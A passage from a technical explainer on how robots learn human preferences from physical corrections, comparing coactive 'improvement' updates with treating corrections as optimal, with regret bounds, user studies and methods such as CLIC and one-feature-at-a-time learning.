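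The condition can also hold on average rather than every time. If a person fixes the plan completely half the time and otherwise leaves it no better, their feedback has an expected α of 0.5. The robot doesn't need the values of α or the slack, since both appear only in the analysis.

### Why the average regret falls

The guarantee concerns regret averaged over T rounds, and Shivaswamy and Joachims prove it in a few lines. Suppose the weights start at zero, η is 1, and every vector of feature counts has length at most B. Let Δ_t = Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r) be the feature difference in round t.

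The squared length of the estimated weights after an update is

‖θ̂_{t+1}‖² = ‖θ̂_t‖² + 2θ̂_t · Δ_t + ‖Δ_t‖² ≤ ‖θ̂_t‖² + 4B².

The middle term can't be positive, because the robot chose ξ_r as the best trajectory under θ̂_t. The last term is at most 4B², because Δ_t is the difference between two vectors of length at most B. After T rounds, the length of the estimate is therefore at most 2B√T.

The estimate is also the sum of all the feature differences, so multiplying it by the true weights gives the total true improvement from all the corrections:

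θ · θ̂_{T+1} = Σ θ · Δ_t.

A product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so this total is at most 2B‖θ‖√T. Under the α-informative condition, the total improvement is also at least α times the total regret, minus the total slack. Combining the two and dividing by αT gives

average regret ≤ 2B‖θ‖ / (α√T) + (total slack) / (αT).

The total improvement from the person's corrections can grow only in proportion to √T. Large improvements must therefore become rare, because continued large improvements would make the total grow in proportion to T. Each correction closes at least a fixed share of the gap, apart from slack, so the gaps must also become small on average.

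The proof does not require ξ_h to be the best trajectory, but it does require the planner to find a trajectory that scores at least as high as ξ_h under the current weights. A planner that searches badly can violate this condition, however good the person's corrections are.

### What the bound is worth

Under this bound, weaker feedback requires many more rounds to reach the same guarantee. With no slack, and with B‖θ‖ set to 1 for simplicity, the bound is 2/(α√T). Bringing it down to 0.1 takes 400 rounds at α = 1 and 6,400 at α = 0.25, because dividing α by four means √T must be four times as large, and T 16 times.

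The actual difference can be much smaller. When Shivaswamy and Joachims simulated users on a Yahoo! search dataset, regret was higher at α = 0.1 than at α = 1, but by far less than a factor of ten. The simulated users had to close at least a tenth of the gap and often closed much more. In a second test, on film recommendations, the users chose the worst film that still met the condition. Regret then fell much faster at higher values of α, although even a moderate α reduced it substantially within tens of rounds.

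For a person correcting a robot arm, the more serious limitation is the number of rounds. In the example above, regret in any one round can't exceed 2, and at α = 0.25 the bound doesn't fall below 2 until after round 16. The bound therefore gives no assurance to someone who pushes the arm five times. It is much more useful for a robot that keeps its weights over weeks of tasks, if the person's preferences stay the same.

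Better feedback wouldn't improve the 1/√T rate in the worst case. Shivaswamy and Joachims construct a problem in which every round involves a new feature, so what the learner learned in earlier rounds doesn't help. Even with perfect corrections, its average regret falls no faster than 1/√T. A robot with only three features can't keep encountering new ones, so it may well learn faster than the bound suggests.

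More rounds remove the effect of weak feedback, but not necessarily the effect of slack. Suppose α is 0.5 and one correction in ten makes things worse, with a slack of 0.2. The average slack is then 0.02, so the bound settles at 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 however long the robot learns. If the person makes bad corrections only while getting used to the robot, the amount those corrections add to the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

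Slack can come from the robot's features as well as from the person's correction. Shivaswamy and Joachims repeated the search test with real relevance ratings. No weighted sum of the available features could match these ratings exactly, and regret levelled off above zero. Over most of the run, the learner still did better than a conventional ranking method retrained periodically on all past feedback. The learner took about 30 minutes of computing, while the conventional method took about 20 hours.

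### Deriving the same update from a push

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues derived this update differently. They first asked how a perfectly reasoning robot should respond to a push, then simplified the answer until a robot arm could compute it while someone was holding the arm.

Losey and colleagues start by treating the person's weights θ as a hidden part of the state of the world, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process. An exact solution would balance doing the task now against learning more about θ, and would account for future pushes. For a seven-joint arm and three features, the state has 17 dimensions, made up of a position and a velocity for each joint plus the three weights. They note that recent solvers couldn't find an exact answer within a second even for a toy problem with a four-dimensional state.

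To make the problem manageable, Losey and colleagues pretend that the robot will learn θ at the next moment. This separates estimation from control, so the robot can update its beliefs about θ and then act on them as if no more information were coming. The drawback is that the robot never acts deliberately to learn, for example by trying a lower path to see whether the person objects. It also plans without counting on future pushes, which the researchers regard as desirable because a robot shouldn't rely on people to move it.

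The next simplification replaces the full range of beliefs with the most probable weights, θ̂. The robot then has no record of how sure it is, so it can't distinguish a weight based on one ambiguous push from one based on twenty clear ones.

To evaluate a push directly, the robot would still have to work out, for every possible θ, how well the rest of the task would go afterwards. Instead, it compares its plan with the intended trajectory, so the evidence depends on how the designer chose to spread the push. The comparison also leaves out preferences about timing, which Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues say would need a different way of inferring what the person intended.

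Laplace's method then leaves only the difference in reward between the new plan and the old one, at the price, as in the cup example earlier, of any upper limit on a weight. A bell-shaped prior centred on the robot's initial weights θ̂₀ keeps the estimate in check. If the pushes are independent of one another given θ, the most probable weights are those that maximise

Σ θ · (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − ‖θ − θ̂₀‖² / (2η).

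Setting the derivative to zero gives

θ̂ = θ̂₀ + η Σ (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)),

and each new push adds one term to the sum. That is the coactive update. Because it changes the weight of every feature that the push affected, Losey and colleagues call it all-at-once learning.

The derivation gives the learning rate η a meaning as the variance of the prior, so a designer who has little confidence in the initial weights should choose a large η. A drawback of the independence assumption is that one long push counts as many separate pieces of evidence, because the arm updates at every time step while the person is touching it.

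Using the same formula is not enough to secure the regret guarantee, which depends on how much ξ_h improves on ξ_r. Here the robot constructs ξ_h itself from a force applied at one point, and the result can be worse than ξ_r even when the push was well judged. When it is, the error enters the bound as slack.

### Testing the approximations in simulation

To test how much these simplifications worsened performance, Losey and colleagues simulated a robot as a point moving in a plane, carrying a cup that the person wanted closer to the table. They compared the update with a fuller solution that kept a probability for each possible weight. When the simulated person chose pushes according to the robot's model of people, normalised regret was 0.62 for the update and 0.55 for the fuller solution. In another version, the person guided the cup back to the preferred path whenever it strayed too far.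 The fuller solution again did slightly better, partly because the person corrected it at one fewer time step, and both had much less regret than a robot under impedance control.

Losey and colleagues call the difference negligible compared with the gain over impedance control, which seems fair for this task. But the fuller solution also separates estimation from control, so the comparison doesn't measure what the robot loses by never seeking information. The task also had only one unknown weight, and the fuller solution chose between just two values for it, 0 and 1. A task with several uncertain weights could well produce a larger gap.

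They also compared learning with deforming, an earlier method in which the robot adopts the bent path as its new plan but leaves its objective unchanged. The simulated person wanted the cup kept away from a laptop. The learning robot followed the preferred path by itself after four corrections. The deforming robot needed more corrections and more effort from the person, because each push altered only a stretch of the path and the person had to build the full detour piece by piece. Both robots interpreted the force in the same way, so the advantage came from using the bent path as evidence and replanning the rest of the task. This advantage depends on the robot already having distance from the laptop as a feature.

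### The study with ten people

In the study comparing the learning arm with impedance control, the ten participants did each of the three tasks twice with each robot, and the researchers varied which robot came first. Each run lasted 15 seconds. The cost of a run was the difference between the relevant feature, such as the cup's tilt, and its value on the desired trajectory.

The improvements already mentioned in force (F(1, 116) = 86.29), contact time (F = 75.52) and cost (F = 21.85) all had p < 0.0001, but these figures probably overstate the certainty. Ten people did three tasks twice with each of two robots, making 120 runs, and the 116 degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis treated every run as independent, although runs by the same person aren't. The survey analysis doesn't have this problem because it counted people, and the differences were still very large. On a seven-point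 scale where higher scores meant less need to keep correcting the robot, the learning arm scored 5.10 and the impedance-controlled one 1.25. For working with the person on the task, the scores were 4.80 and 1.80.

Learning brought no gain in predictability, with the learning arm scoring 4.70 and the impedance-controlled arm 4.90 (p = 0.82). An arm that always springs back to the same path is easy to understand even though the path is wrong, whereas one that has just changed its objective may move differently for the rest of the task. Participants also improved marginally on their second attempt with impedance control but not with learning, and the researchers suggest that impedance control may be easier to get used to.

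People could feel something of the arm's plan. Whenever its weights changed, the arm replanned the whole path from the start rather than from wherever the person had pushed it, so it kept resisting attempts to move it off the new path. Losey and colleagues explain that without this resistance, a person couldn't easily feel where the robot planned to go or whether it needed another push. Judging by the ratings, the resistance wasn't enough to make the arm's behaviour more predictable.

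The participants all had technical backgrounds, and each task had only one weight to learn, with the weight on path length fixed. A clumsy push could move the unknown weight too far or in the wrong direction, but couldn't teach the robot anything false about a second feature. The study is good evidence that an arm should learn from deliberate pushes, but it couldn't show what happens when a push changes several features at once.

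### Other kinds of feedback

Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, extend the guarantee to a robot that receives mixed feedback, such as steering corrections, preferences and instructions like "avoid doors". Their meta-algorithm turns each piece of feedback into a loss function that assigns a penalty to every available action, and a standard online learning algorithm keeps the total penalty low. Here α is the share of the true gap that the action with the lowest penalty closes. If the penalties are steep enough to cover the true regret, and the robot's policy can bring them close to zero, average regret again falls as 1/(α√T). Coactive learning doesn't meet the last condition, so the general argument gives only a bound on total regret that grows in proportion to T. That bound doesn't show that average regret falls, and Schmittle and colleagues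 have to return to the original proof to get a useful one.

By 2015, Shivaswamy and Joachims could list uses of coactive learning in pattern discovery and robotic monitoring as well as in search and robot arms. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) have since applied it to text in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*. When somebody edits a language model's draft, the result is usually better than the draft but rarely the best possible version, so Tucker and colleagues train the model to prefer the edited text to its own without treating the edit as optimal. In the usual method, the language model writes both versions and a person has to label the better one. Here, the comparison comes from editing the person was doing anyway.

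Tucker and colleagues also prove a regret bound that doesn't require the reward to be a weighted sum of features. It depends on how many errors the learner makes when ranking pairs, weighted by the reward lost to each error. When the reward is a weighted sum, it reduces to the bound above. Nobody can calculate that quantity in advance for a large neural network, so the evidence for using the method on such networks comes from experiments. The method learned faster than the usual one on three benchmarks (film reviews, summaries and a chat assistant), with models of 124 million to 13 billion parameters, even when the feedback was weak or noisy.

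## What goes wrong when a correction is treated as optimal

Suppose a person pushes the robot's cup down from 60 cm above the table to 45 cm. The robot then carries it at 45 cm, and the same person pushes it down again, to 35 cm. If the robot treats each correction as optimal, it treats 45 cm and 35 cm as two noisy estimates of the best height. Under the noise model used earlier, the best fit is their average, 40 cm, so the robot raises the cup by 5 cm and undoes half of the second push.

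Under the improvement reading, the first push implies that the preferred height h* is below 52.5 cm, and the second implies that it is below 40 cm. The two pushes are consistent, and every height below 40 cm remains possible. Under the optimal reading, the estimate is exactly 40 cm. Someone who prefers 40 cm likes 45 and 35 cm equally, so a robot that settles on 40 cm has inferred that the person gained nothing by the second push, from 45 to 35 cm.

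Treating the correction as optimal fails here because the person stopped short the first time. People naturally do this, since they can push a little, look at the result and then decide whether to push further. But the robot keeps counting that first stopping point as a goal, so a person who wants the cup at 35 cm has to push it there nine times before the average comes down to 36 cm.

Stopping short also produces contradictory data. If both pushes were optimal, 45 cm would have to be both better and worse than 35 cm, which is impossible for any value of h*. The robot can only treat the conflict as noise, even though the person was consistently moving the cup towards one height.

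Meanwhile, each push makes the robot more confident. With the reward multiplied by 0.01, as before, and no prior view about the height, one push gives a bell curve of plausible heights with a standard deviation of about 7 cm. After two pushes, the curve is centred on 40 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. If the person wants the cup at 30 cm, the robot now assigns only about a 2% probability to a preferred height of 30 cm or lower. The curve's width depends only on the number of pushes, so the robot is as confident after two pushes that disagree as after two that match.

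The coactive update, which has the regret guarantee, avoids this problem. In the cup example, the unknown weight is 2h*, and each push changes it by η times the change in height. Starting from an estimate of 60 cm with η = 2, the first push lowers the weight from 120 to 90, which puts h* at 45 cm, and the second lowers it to 70, which puts h* at 35 cm. With a smaller or larger learning rate, the estimate would move less or more than the person's hand, but a downward push would never raise it.

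### The grocery-checkout experiment

Jain and colleagues tested the coactive update on checkout tasks that also allow a comparison of the two readings. Baxter, a two-armed robot, had to move groceries across a counter. Some of the 16 tasks depended mainly on the item itself, such as fruit that bruises. Others depended on the surroundings, as with a carton of eggs that should stay upright and near the counter, or on a person standing close to a knife. An expert rated 1,300 trajectories from 1 to 5. The researchers used these ratings only to judge how well each learner ranked the trajectories, not for training.

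The measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain or nDCG, comes from web search. For the top k trajectories in a ranking, one adds up

rating of the trajectory in position i / log₂(i + 1),

and divides the total by the total for the best possible ranking. For nDCG@1, only the top trajectory counts, so the measure is that trajectory's rating divided by the highest rating available. A learner that puts a trajectory rated 4 first when another has a 5 scores 0.8. The worst possible choice in that case scores 0.2 rather than zero, because the ratings start at 1.

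Jain and colleagues later added the household tasks, which used a second robot (PR2) and 2,100 rated trajectories. The table gives the mean nDCG@1 over 20 rounds of feedback for learners that started with no training.

| Method | Grocery checkout | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that ignores preferences | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Planner with hand-written preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Learner that treats feedback as optimal | 0.45 | 0.54 |
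| Learner that treats feedback as an improvement | 0.89 | 0.85 |

On checkout tasks with a person nearby, the learner that assumed optimal feedback scored 0.33 after 20 rounds of feedback, barely above the 0.31 of a planner that ignored preferences. The learner that treated feedback as an improvement scored 0.90. On household tasks like pouring water or putting a pen in a holder, the two learners scored 0.83 and 0.93 respectively, so assuming optimal feedback sometimes does little harm.

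The learner that assumed optimal feedback was MMP-online, Jain and colleagues' online version of maximum margin planning, a method that Ratliff and colleagues designed for learning from demonstrations. Maximum margin planning looks for weights under which the demonstrated trajectory scores higher than every alternative by a margin that grows as the alternative differs more from the demonstration. After each correction, MMP-online added the corrected trajectory to its training set as if it were an optimal demonstration, then retrained on the whole set.

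Jain and colleagues blame its poor results on the contradictory examples that built up in this training set. For the cup, with a margin of m between the two heights, the examples would require

R(45) ≥ R(35) + m and R(35) ≥ R(45) + m.

Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2m, which is impossible for any positive margin. MMP-online can still produce weights because it trains a support vector machine, which allows violations with a penalty, but those weights are a compromise between requirements that the person never expressed.

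This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the learners also differed in how they trained. The improvement learner compared each correction with the robot's own proposal and took one small step. MMP-online compared each correction with all the sampled trajectories and refitted its weights to the whole history. The difference of 0.44 at the checkout therefore combines the effects of interpretation and training method. A fairer test would retrain both learners on all past feedback and vary only whether they treat each correction as better than the robot's proposal or better than every alternative. Poor tuning of MMP-online is a less likely explanation, because the researchers chose its main setting after seeing the results, which gave it an advantage.

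Jain and colleagues also varied how good the feedback was. In the strongest version, the user saw the robot's five top-ranked trajectories and clicked the best one. In the weakest, the five were chosen at random, so even the best of them might be poor. The improvement learner needed more rounds with the random selection but kept getting better.

### Five people and a checkout robot

The same group then had five undergraduates who weren't involved in the research train Baxter on ten checkout tasks until they were satisfied with the robot's top choice. Each task took an average of about five and a half minutes and five corrections, three picked from the ranked list and two made by hand. On the harder tasks, people more often moved the arm by hand, which let them fix a bad waypoint precisely.

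Each participant rated the trajectories they had taught and those taught by the others. Participants rated their own trajectories 3.8 out of 5 on average. Each person's average rating of their own trajectories differed by 0.6 on average from the rating others gave them, and the others' rating was sometimes higher, so preferences seem to have varied only modestly.

After about five corrections, the participants preferred the robot's trajectories to those of a system that had learned directly from the expert's ratings but received no feedback on the new tasks. Two of the five participants gave that system low scores from the start, which suggests that their preferences differed from the expert's. An expert's idea of the best trajectory can be wrong for a particular user, and a few rough corrections from that user may be more valuable than the expert's judgment.

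This study did not include MMP-online. Its results show that people can train a robot in a few minutes through improvements, but not that the same people would have struggled with a learner that treated their corrections as optimal.

### When the optimal reading works

Treating a correction as optimal is easy to implement. A designer can feed corrections into any method built for demonstrations, and doesn't need to record what the robot was going to do before the person stepped in.

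The optimal reading is also right when people make the full correction. If somebody who wants the cup at 40 cm pushes it straight from 60 to 40 cm, the optimal reading gives the correct height after one push, while the improvement reading only narrows it to somewhere below 50 cm. The optimal reading might therefore work better for a factory robot corrected by a trained operator with a clear target.

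The two readings can also produce the same update, as noted earlier, and maximum margin planning without its margin is an example. For a single correction, the quantity the method tries to reduce is

max over ξ of [θ · Φ(ξ) + L(ξ, ξ_h)] − θ · Φ(ξ_h).

The loss term L creates the margin by giving a bonus to trajectories that differ from the corrected one. A small step that reduces the objective adds η(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ̃)) to the weights, where ξ̃ is the trajectory with the highest total in the square brackets. Without L, ξ̃ is the trajectory that scores highest under the current weights, which is the robot's own plan ξ_r, so the step becomes the coactive update η(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)). This derivation also leaves out the usual penalty on large weights. Jain and colleagues note that their update resembles that of Ratliff and colleagues.

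The robot in the cup example raised the cup because it had stored the push to 45 cm and fitted it again alongside the push to 35 cm. It could have avoided this by taking one such step after each push and then discarding the push. But discarding corrections is wasteful when each one takes a person some effort, and it is especially awkward for neural networks because engineers usually train them on the same data many times.

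### Corrections as action labels

Many newer robots have no list of features with weights. Instead, a neural network called a policy turns camera images and joint positions directly into the robot's next action. The common way to train a policy is behaviour cloning, in which the network learns to produce the action that a person took in the same situation. If a person takes over from the robot and performs action a_h in state s, training reduces

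−log π(a_h | s),

where π(a_h | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the person's action. This is the optimal reading applied to a single action, because training pushes probability towards exactly a_h. The action that the robot was about to take, and that the person rejected, doesn't appear in the formula.

*From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari et al., 2025) separates two kinds of correction. In an absolute correction, the person takes control and shows the robot what to do, while in a relative correction they indicate only a direction, such as "further left". An older family of methods called COACH turns a relative correction into a label by moving the robot's action a small step in the indicated direction, then trains the policy to copy that label.

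Once the policy has improved beyond one of these labels, training on that label pulls the policy back towards worse behaviour, just as the stored push to 45 cm pulled the cup up from 35 cm. According to Li and colleagues, users of such methods often have to keep only recent feedback for this reason.

### Sets of acceptable actions

Li and colleagues' own method, CLIC, replaces the label with a set of acceptable actions. In its simplest form, the set contains every action closer to the person's action than to the robot's. If an action is only a height for the cup, the set contains every height below 52.5 cm after the first push and every height below 40 cm after the second. The improvement reading gives the same ranges, although CLIC has no reward function.

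Half of all possible actions is a very large set when an action has six or seven dimensions, so CLIC usually adds more boundaries to narrow the set to roughly a cone that opens in the direction of the correction. For absolute corrections, it can instead use a ball centred on the person's action. As the ball shrinks to a point, CLIC becomes ordinary copying.

CLIC takes the probabilities that the policy currently gives to different actions, raises those of actions inside the set, lowers the rest, and trains the policy network towards the result. This gradual change from what the policy already does matters because the set may still contain many bad actions. Performance was significantly worse when the researchers treated all the actions in the set as equally good.

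Repeated corrections in the same state leave only good actions in the overlap between the sets, as long as every set contains at least one good action, the policy keeps trying the actions still in the overlap, and the person keeps correcting the bad ones. A real robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so CLIC relies on the network to generalize from one state to similar ones.

Li and colleagues tested CLIC on four simulated manipulation tasks, with a scripted expert as the teacher. The table shows success rates, averaged over the four tasks, for the cone version and for diffusion policy, a widely used type of network trained here to copy the teacher's actions.

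| Teacher's corrections | Copying (diffusion policy) | CLIC with cones |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate actions | 96% | 95% |
| Actions with random noise | 34% | 91% |
| Small steps in the right direction | 1.5% | 93% |

Copying worked as well as CLIC when the corrections were accurate, which supports treating corrections as optimal when people correct the action fully. It almost never succeeded when the corrections were small steps, partly because diffusion policy was never designed for this kind of feedback. D-COACH, a neural version of COACH that was designed for it, succeeded 39% of the time. The scripted teacher in these tests also pointed in exactly the right direction, which people can't always do.

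The designer still has to guess how informative people's corrections are. The ball version of CLIC had the highest average success rate, 97%, when the teacher gave accurate actions, but it failed every task when the teacher gave only small steps, because the balls around those steps didn't contain the right action. The width of the cone also matters. In one task, the policy learned less from accurate corrections once the cone was wider than 120 degrees. When the teacher's directions were off by 45 degrees, success fell if the cone was narrower than 90 degrees, because the cone could then exclude the right action.

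CLIC also did better on a real robot arm that had to push a T-shaped block into a U-shaped one. It succeeded 80% of the time from the ten hardest starting positions, compared with 30% for diffusion policy and 10% for another copying method. The copying methods learned from corrections that people had given while CLIC was controlling the arm, so the data may have suited CLIC's mistakes. However, a new CLIC policy trained on the same recordings had a similar success rate, so live interaction doesn't explain the difference.

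In another test, the arm poured marbles from a bottle into a bowl, and the teacher could choose the type of correction. The teacher took over completely while the policy was poor, then switched to small directional corrections once it needed only adjustment. The same person's input can therefore be close to a demonstration at first and only an improvement later, so a robot that interprets every correction the same way will be wrong for part of the training.

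*Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (2026) extends CLIC's sets to diffusion policies that plan a short series of actions at once. Exact labels are a particular problem for such policies because several slightly different series may all be acceptable.

### Comparisons and penalties

Preference learning makes a weaker assumption than CLIC, requiring only that the policy favour the person's action over the robot's. Li and colleagues cite Proxy Value Propagation, in which a network learns to score the person's action higher than the robot's. Other methods compare stretches of motion around an intervention instead of single actions.

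A single comparison may constrain a neural network too little. In the cup example, knowing that 35 cm is better than 45 cm rules out every preferred height above 40 cm, but only because the reward has a known shape with a single peak. A flexible network isn't restricted to that shape, so it can rank 35 cm above 45 cm and still give most of its probability to 80 cm, a height that wasn't in the comparison.

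In Li and colleagues' simulations with accurate corrections, Proxy Value Propagation succeeded 44% of the time on one task and never on the other three. Li and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, so its inventors might have got better results. They also show that comparisons can be enough for a simpler policy whose actions follow a bell curve, because preferring one action to another moves the centre of the curve. The failure comes from combining a weak constraint with a very flexible network.

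*RLIF* (2023) learns from when a person intervenes rather than from the corrected action. It gives the robot a negative reward in the states where a person intervened, then uses reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward) to find behaviour that leads to fewer interventions. It needs no separate measure of success at the task. Pushing the cup down from 60 cm and then from 45 cm would count against both heights, without implying that either 45 or 35 cm was ideal. However, the robot depends on the person's judgement about when to step in. If the person tolerates a cup that is slightly too high, the robot has no reason to carry it lower.

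### A study that uses corrections without copying them

In *When, Where, and What to Correct*, Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026) tested copying corrections on a humanoid robot. The tasks were stacking trays, inserting a marker into a narrow groove and stacking cups. The robot's existing policy, trained on about 55 demonstrations per task, usually completed most of the task but then failed at the precise part. In eight to ten runs per task, a person used a handheld controller to add small adjustments to the robot's movements when it needed help. The researchers kept the original policy fixed throughout and trained a second, small network to supply the adjustments.

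In Adaptive Residual Correction, the robot learns when to adjust from the moments just before a person stepped in, and it learns which combinations of joint movements are useful from the adjustments the person made. Although the arm has seven joints, two or three combinations accounted for at least 96% of the squared magnitude of the human adjustments. The robot then practises by itself within those limits and uses reinforcement learning, with a reward for succeeding at the task, to learn which adjustment to make.

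For comparison, a second robot policy learned to predict the person's adjustment and apply it at the moments the same switch selected. Each method had 12 attempts per task.

| Task | Original policy | Copying the corrections | Adaptive Residual Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Marker | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Copying the corrections succeeded in 11 of 36 attempts, one fewer than the unchanged policy, and seems to have made performance worse on the trays. Adaptive Residual Correction succeeded in 27. Each task had only 12 attempts, though, so the difference between seven and five successes on the marker could easily be chance.

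Singh and colleagues argue that a correction rescues the robot from one situation and may not work if copied elsewhere. Somebody might nudge a cup into a sensible position and still knock over another object. This problem differs from stopping short, because a correction can be good when the person makes it and still be a poor training label.

The comparison doesn't isolate that problem, because copying wasn't the only difference between the two methods. Adaptive Residual Correction practised by itself and received a reward for completing the task, while the copying policy got no feedback on whether its adjustments worked. The copying policy also had to choose among movements of all seven joints, while Adaptive Residual Correction searched only two or three combinations.

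To control for the difference in freedom of movement, Singh and colleagues trained another copying policy and restricted it to the same combinations and maximum sizes. Its adjustments still differed greatly from those learned through reward. In the same 2,499 states, the median size of its largest joint adjustment was 0.52 degrees, against 0.14 for Adaptive Residual Correction. Where the adjustments weren't trivial, the two policies agreed on the direction of the main movement only 38% of the time. But the researchers reported no success rates for the restricted policy, so the control shows that reward leads to different behaviour but not how much of the gain in success comes from it.

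In the control, copying reduced the prediction error on corrections held back from training only from 1.98 to 1.90 degrees, while a perfect predictor limited to the same movements could have reached 1.23. The copying policy had hardly learned to predict what the person would do. Its failures may therefore be due as much to learning from only eight to ten runs as to using human corrections as labels.

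The study does support using corrections as partial guidance. A person's adjustments helped the robot find the right moment and the right kind of movement, and a reward could then determine the exact amount of movement. This requires somebody to define success and let the robot practise, which is feasible for stacking trays. It is much harder for a preference, such as how high to carry a cup near a particular person, where the corrections may be the only evidence of success.

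### How large robot policies label interventions

The largest robot policies still tend to be trained on the assumption that the person's corrections are good. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. It learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and interventions in which an expert takes over by remote control.

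A separate network estimates how many steps remain until the task succeeds. The researchers use this estimate to calculate each action's advantage, or how much it improved the expected outcome. If the advantage is above a threshold, they add the text "Advantage: positive" to the training example. Otherwise they add "Advantage: negative". The model therefore learns from both good and bad actions, and the researchers later run the robot with the positive label to get the better behaviour.

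Amin and colleagues make an exception for human corrections, giving every corrective action a positive label whatever its estimated advantage. They say this is reasonable if human experts always provide good corrective actions. In principle, a positive label means only that an action was better than a threshold, which seems to fit treating a correction as an improvement. But training also makes the model more likely to produce that exact action when given the positive label, so the model still learns to copy the correction. Under this rule, the pushes to 45 and to 35 cm would both be positive examples, and the second push would not change the label on the first.

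Amin and colleagues acknowledge the limits of the assumption. They write that taking over from a running robot is disruptive, that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality, and that corrections don't improve subtler things such as overall speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot behaviour it wouldn't discover by itself, and leave the rest to practice. For mistakes like dropping a coffee filter, almost any competent correction is a big improvement, so it may matter little that it isn't the best one.

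The full method more than doubled successes per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains come from practice and corrections together, so they don't show whether labelling every correction as positive was a good choice.

Other developers have adopted the rule along with the method. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts the method to humanoid robots in shops, also gives human interventions a positive label regardless of their estimated advantage, on the grounds that they show the robot how to recover. Both systems contain a network that estimates whether an action helped, but they ignore its estimate when the action came from a person.

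## Updating one feature at a time

A correction can be an improvement and still teach the robot something the person didn't mean. In the earlier example with two features, a push that lowered the cup also tipped it a little, changing closeness by 0.30 and uprightness by −0.10. With the all-at-once update, the robot learned a slight preference for tilt. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning.

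Reading the correction as an improvement is still correct here. Suppose the person's true weights are 1 for closeness and 0.5 for uprightness. The push raised their reward by 0.30 through closeness and lowered it by 0.05 through uprightness, so the corrected trajectory was better, and their true weights lie in the half-space that the push implies. But that half-space also contains weights that favour a tilted cup. The all-at-once update moves the estimate perpendicular to the half-space's boundary, which in this case shifts it toward favouring tilt.

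People can't easily avoid such side effects, because they hold the arm in one place and a single push can turn several joints. Real users don't isolate the one thing the robot was doing wrong, according to the abstract of the first paper on the problem, which appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018). Some of the resulting errors in the weights partly cancel over time, for example when pushing the cup down sometimes moves it closer to the person and sometimes farther away. Errors from tilt don't cancel this way, because an upright cup becomes less upright whichever way it tips.

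### Working out which feature the person meant

Losey and colleagues assume that the person means to change only one feature at any moment, and have the robot infer which one. The robot's plan ξ_r is the best trajectory under its current weights, so a small change to the weight on feature i would change the plan, and with it the feature counts. The direction of that change is

J_i = ∂Φ(ξ_r) / ∂θ̂_i.

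Somebody who wanted a different weight on feature i, and who corrected the arm perfectly, would change the feature counts exactly in the direction J_i. Real people miss, so the robot scores each feature by how well the observed change ΔΦ matches the ideal one:

P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|J_i · ΔΦ|).

The absolute value is there because the person may want either more or less of the feature. The robot picks the feature with the highest score.

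To see how the scoring works, suppose that raising the weight on closeness would add 1 unit of closeness to the plan and cost 0.2 units of uprightness, because the arm tips the cup a little when it reaches low. Raising the weight on uprightness would do the reverse. The push then scores

- |1 × 0.30 + (−0.2) × (−0.10)| = 0.32 for closeness, and
- |(−0.2) × 0.30 + 1 × (−0.10)| = 0.16 for uprightness,

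so the robot concludes that the person was correcting the height.

A robot can't easily calculate J_i while somebody is pushing it, because it would have to work out how its best plan changes with each weight. Losey and colleagues therefore assume that each weight mainly affects its own feature, and replace J_i with a vector that has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The score for feature i is then the size of that feature's change, |ΔΦ_i|. The robot finds the feature that changed most, adds η times that change to the feature's weight, and leaves the other weights alone.

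If the difference is (0.30, −0.10), both weights start at zero, and η is 1, the new weights are (0.30, 0). The robot has learned to carry the cup lower, but it hasn't learned anything about tilt.

The simplification ignores links between features. If the arm can't follow a low path without tipping the cup, a correction meant to lower the cup should also tilt it somewhat. The full score counts that tilt as extra evidence that the person wants the cup lower, while the simplified score doesn't.

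The assumption applies to each time step, not to the whole task or even a whole push. A person can lower the cup for half a second and then straighten it, and the robot can learn from both movements.

### Why the features need a common scale

Finding the feature that changed most only makes sense if the changes are comparable. Suppose that, averaged over the path, the push lowered the cup by 15 cm and tipped it by 9 degrees. In metres and degrees, the changes are 0.15 and 9, so the robot would conclude that the person was correcting the tilt. In centimetres and radians, they are 15 and about 0.16, so it would conclude that the correction was to the height.

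Losey and colleagues avoid this by scaling every feature to between 0 and 1 and normalising them to have the same sensitivity. If the height can vary by 50 cm and the tilt by 90 degrees, the changes become 0.30 and 0.10, as in the example.

The designer still has to choose the ranges. With a height range of 2 metres, the same push would change closeness by only 0.075, and the robot would learn about tilt instead. Poor scaling also makes weights change too quickly or too slowly in the all-at-once update, but under the one-at-a-time rule it can stop the right weight from changing at all.

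### When the largest change is the wrong one

The rule can fail if the person means to change both features at once, or if the side effect is larger than the change they intended. The table compares the two updates using the true weights of 1 and 0.5. The error, which is 1.25 before any push, is the squared distance between the robot's weights and the true ones.

| What the push does | Change in closeness, uprightness | All-at-once weights | Error | One-at-a-time weights | Error |
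|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the cup, tips it a little by accident | 0.30, −0.10 | 0.30, −0.10 | 0.85 | 0.30, 0 | 0.74 |
| Lowers and straightens it, both on purpose | 0.30, 0.25 | 0.30, 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.30, 0 | 0.74 |
| Lowers it a little, tips it a lot by accident | 0.10, −0.30 | 0.10, −0.30 | 1.45 | 0, −0.30 | 1.64 |

When the person intends both changes, a robot that updates one feature at a time ignores the evidence about uprightness. The person can correct this by continuing to straighten the cup until uprightness is the feature changing most, but doing so takes extra time.

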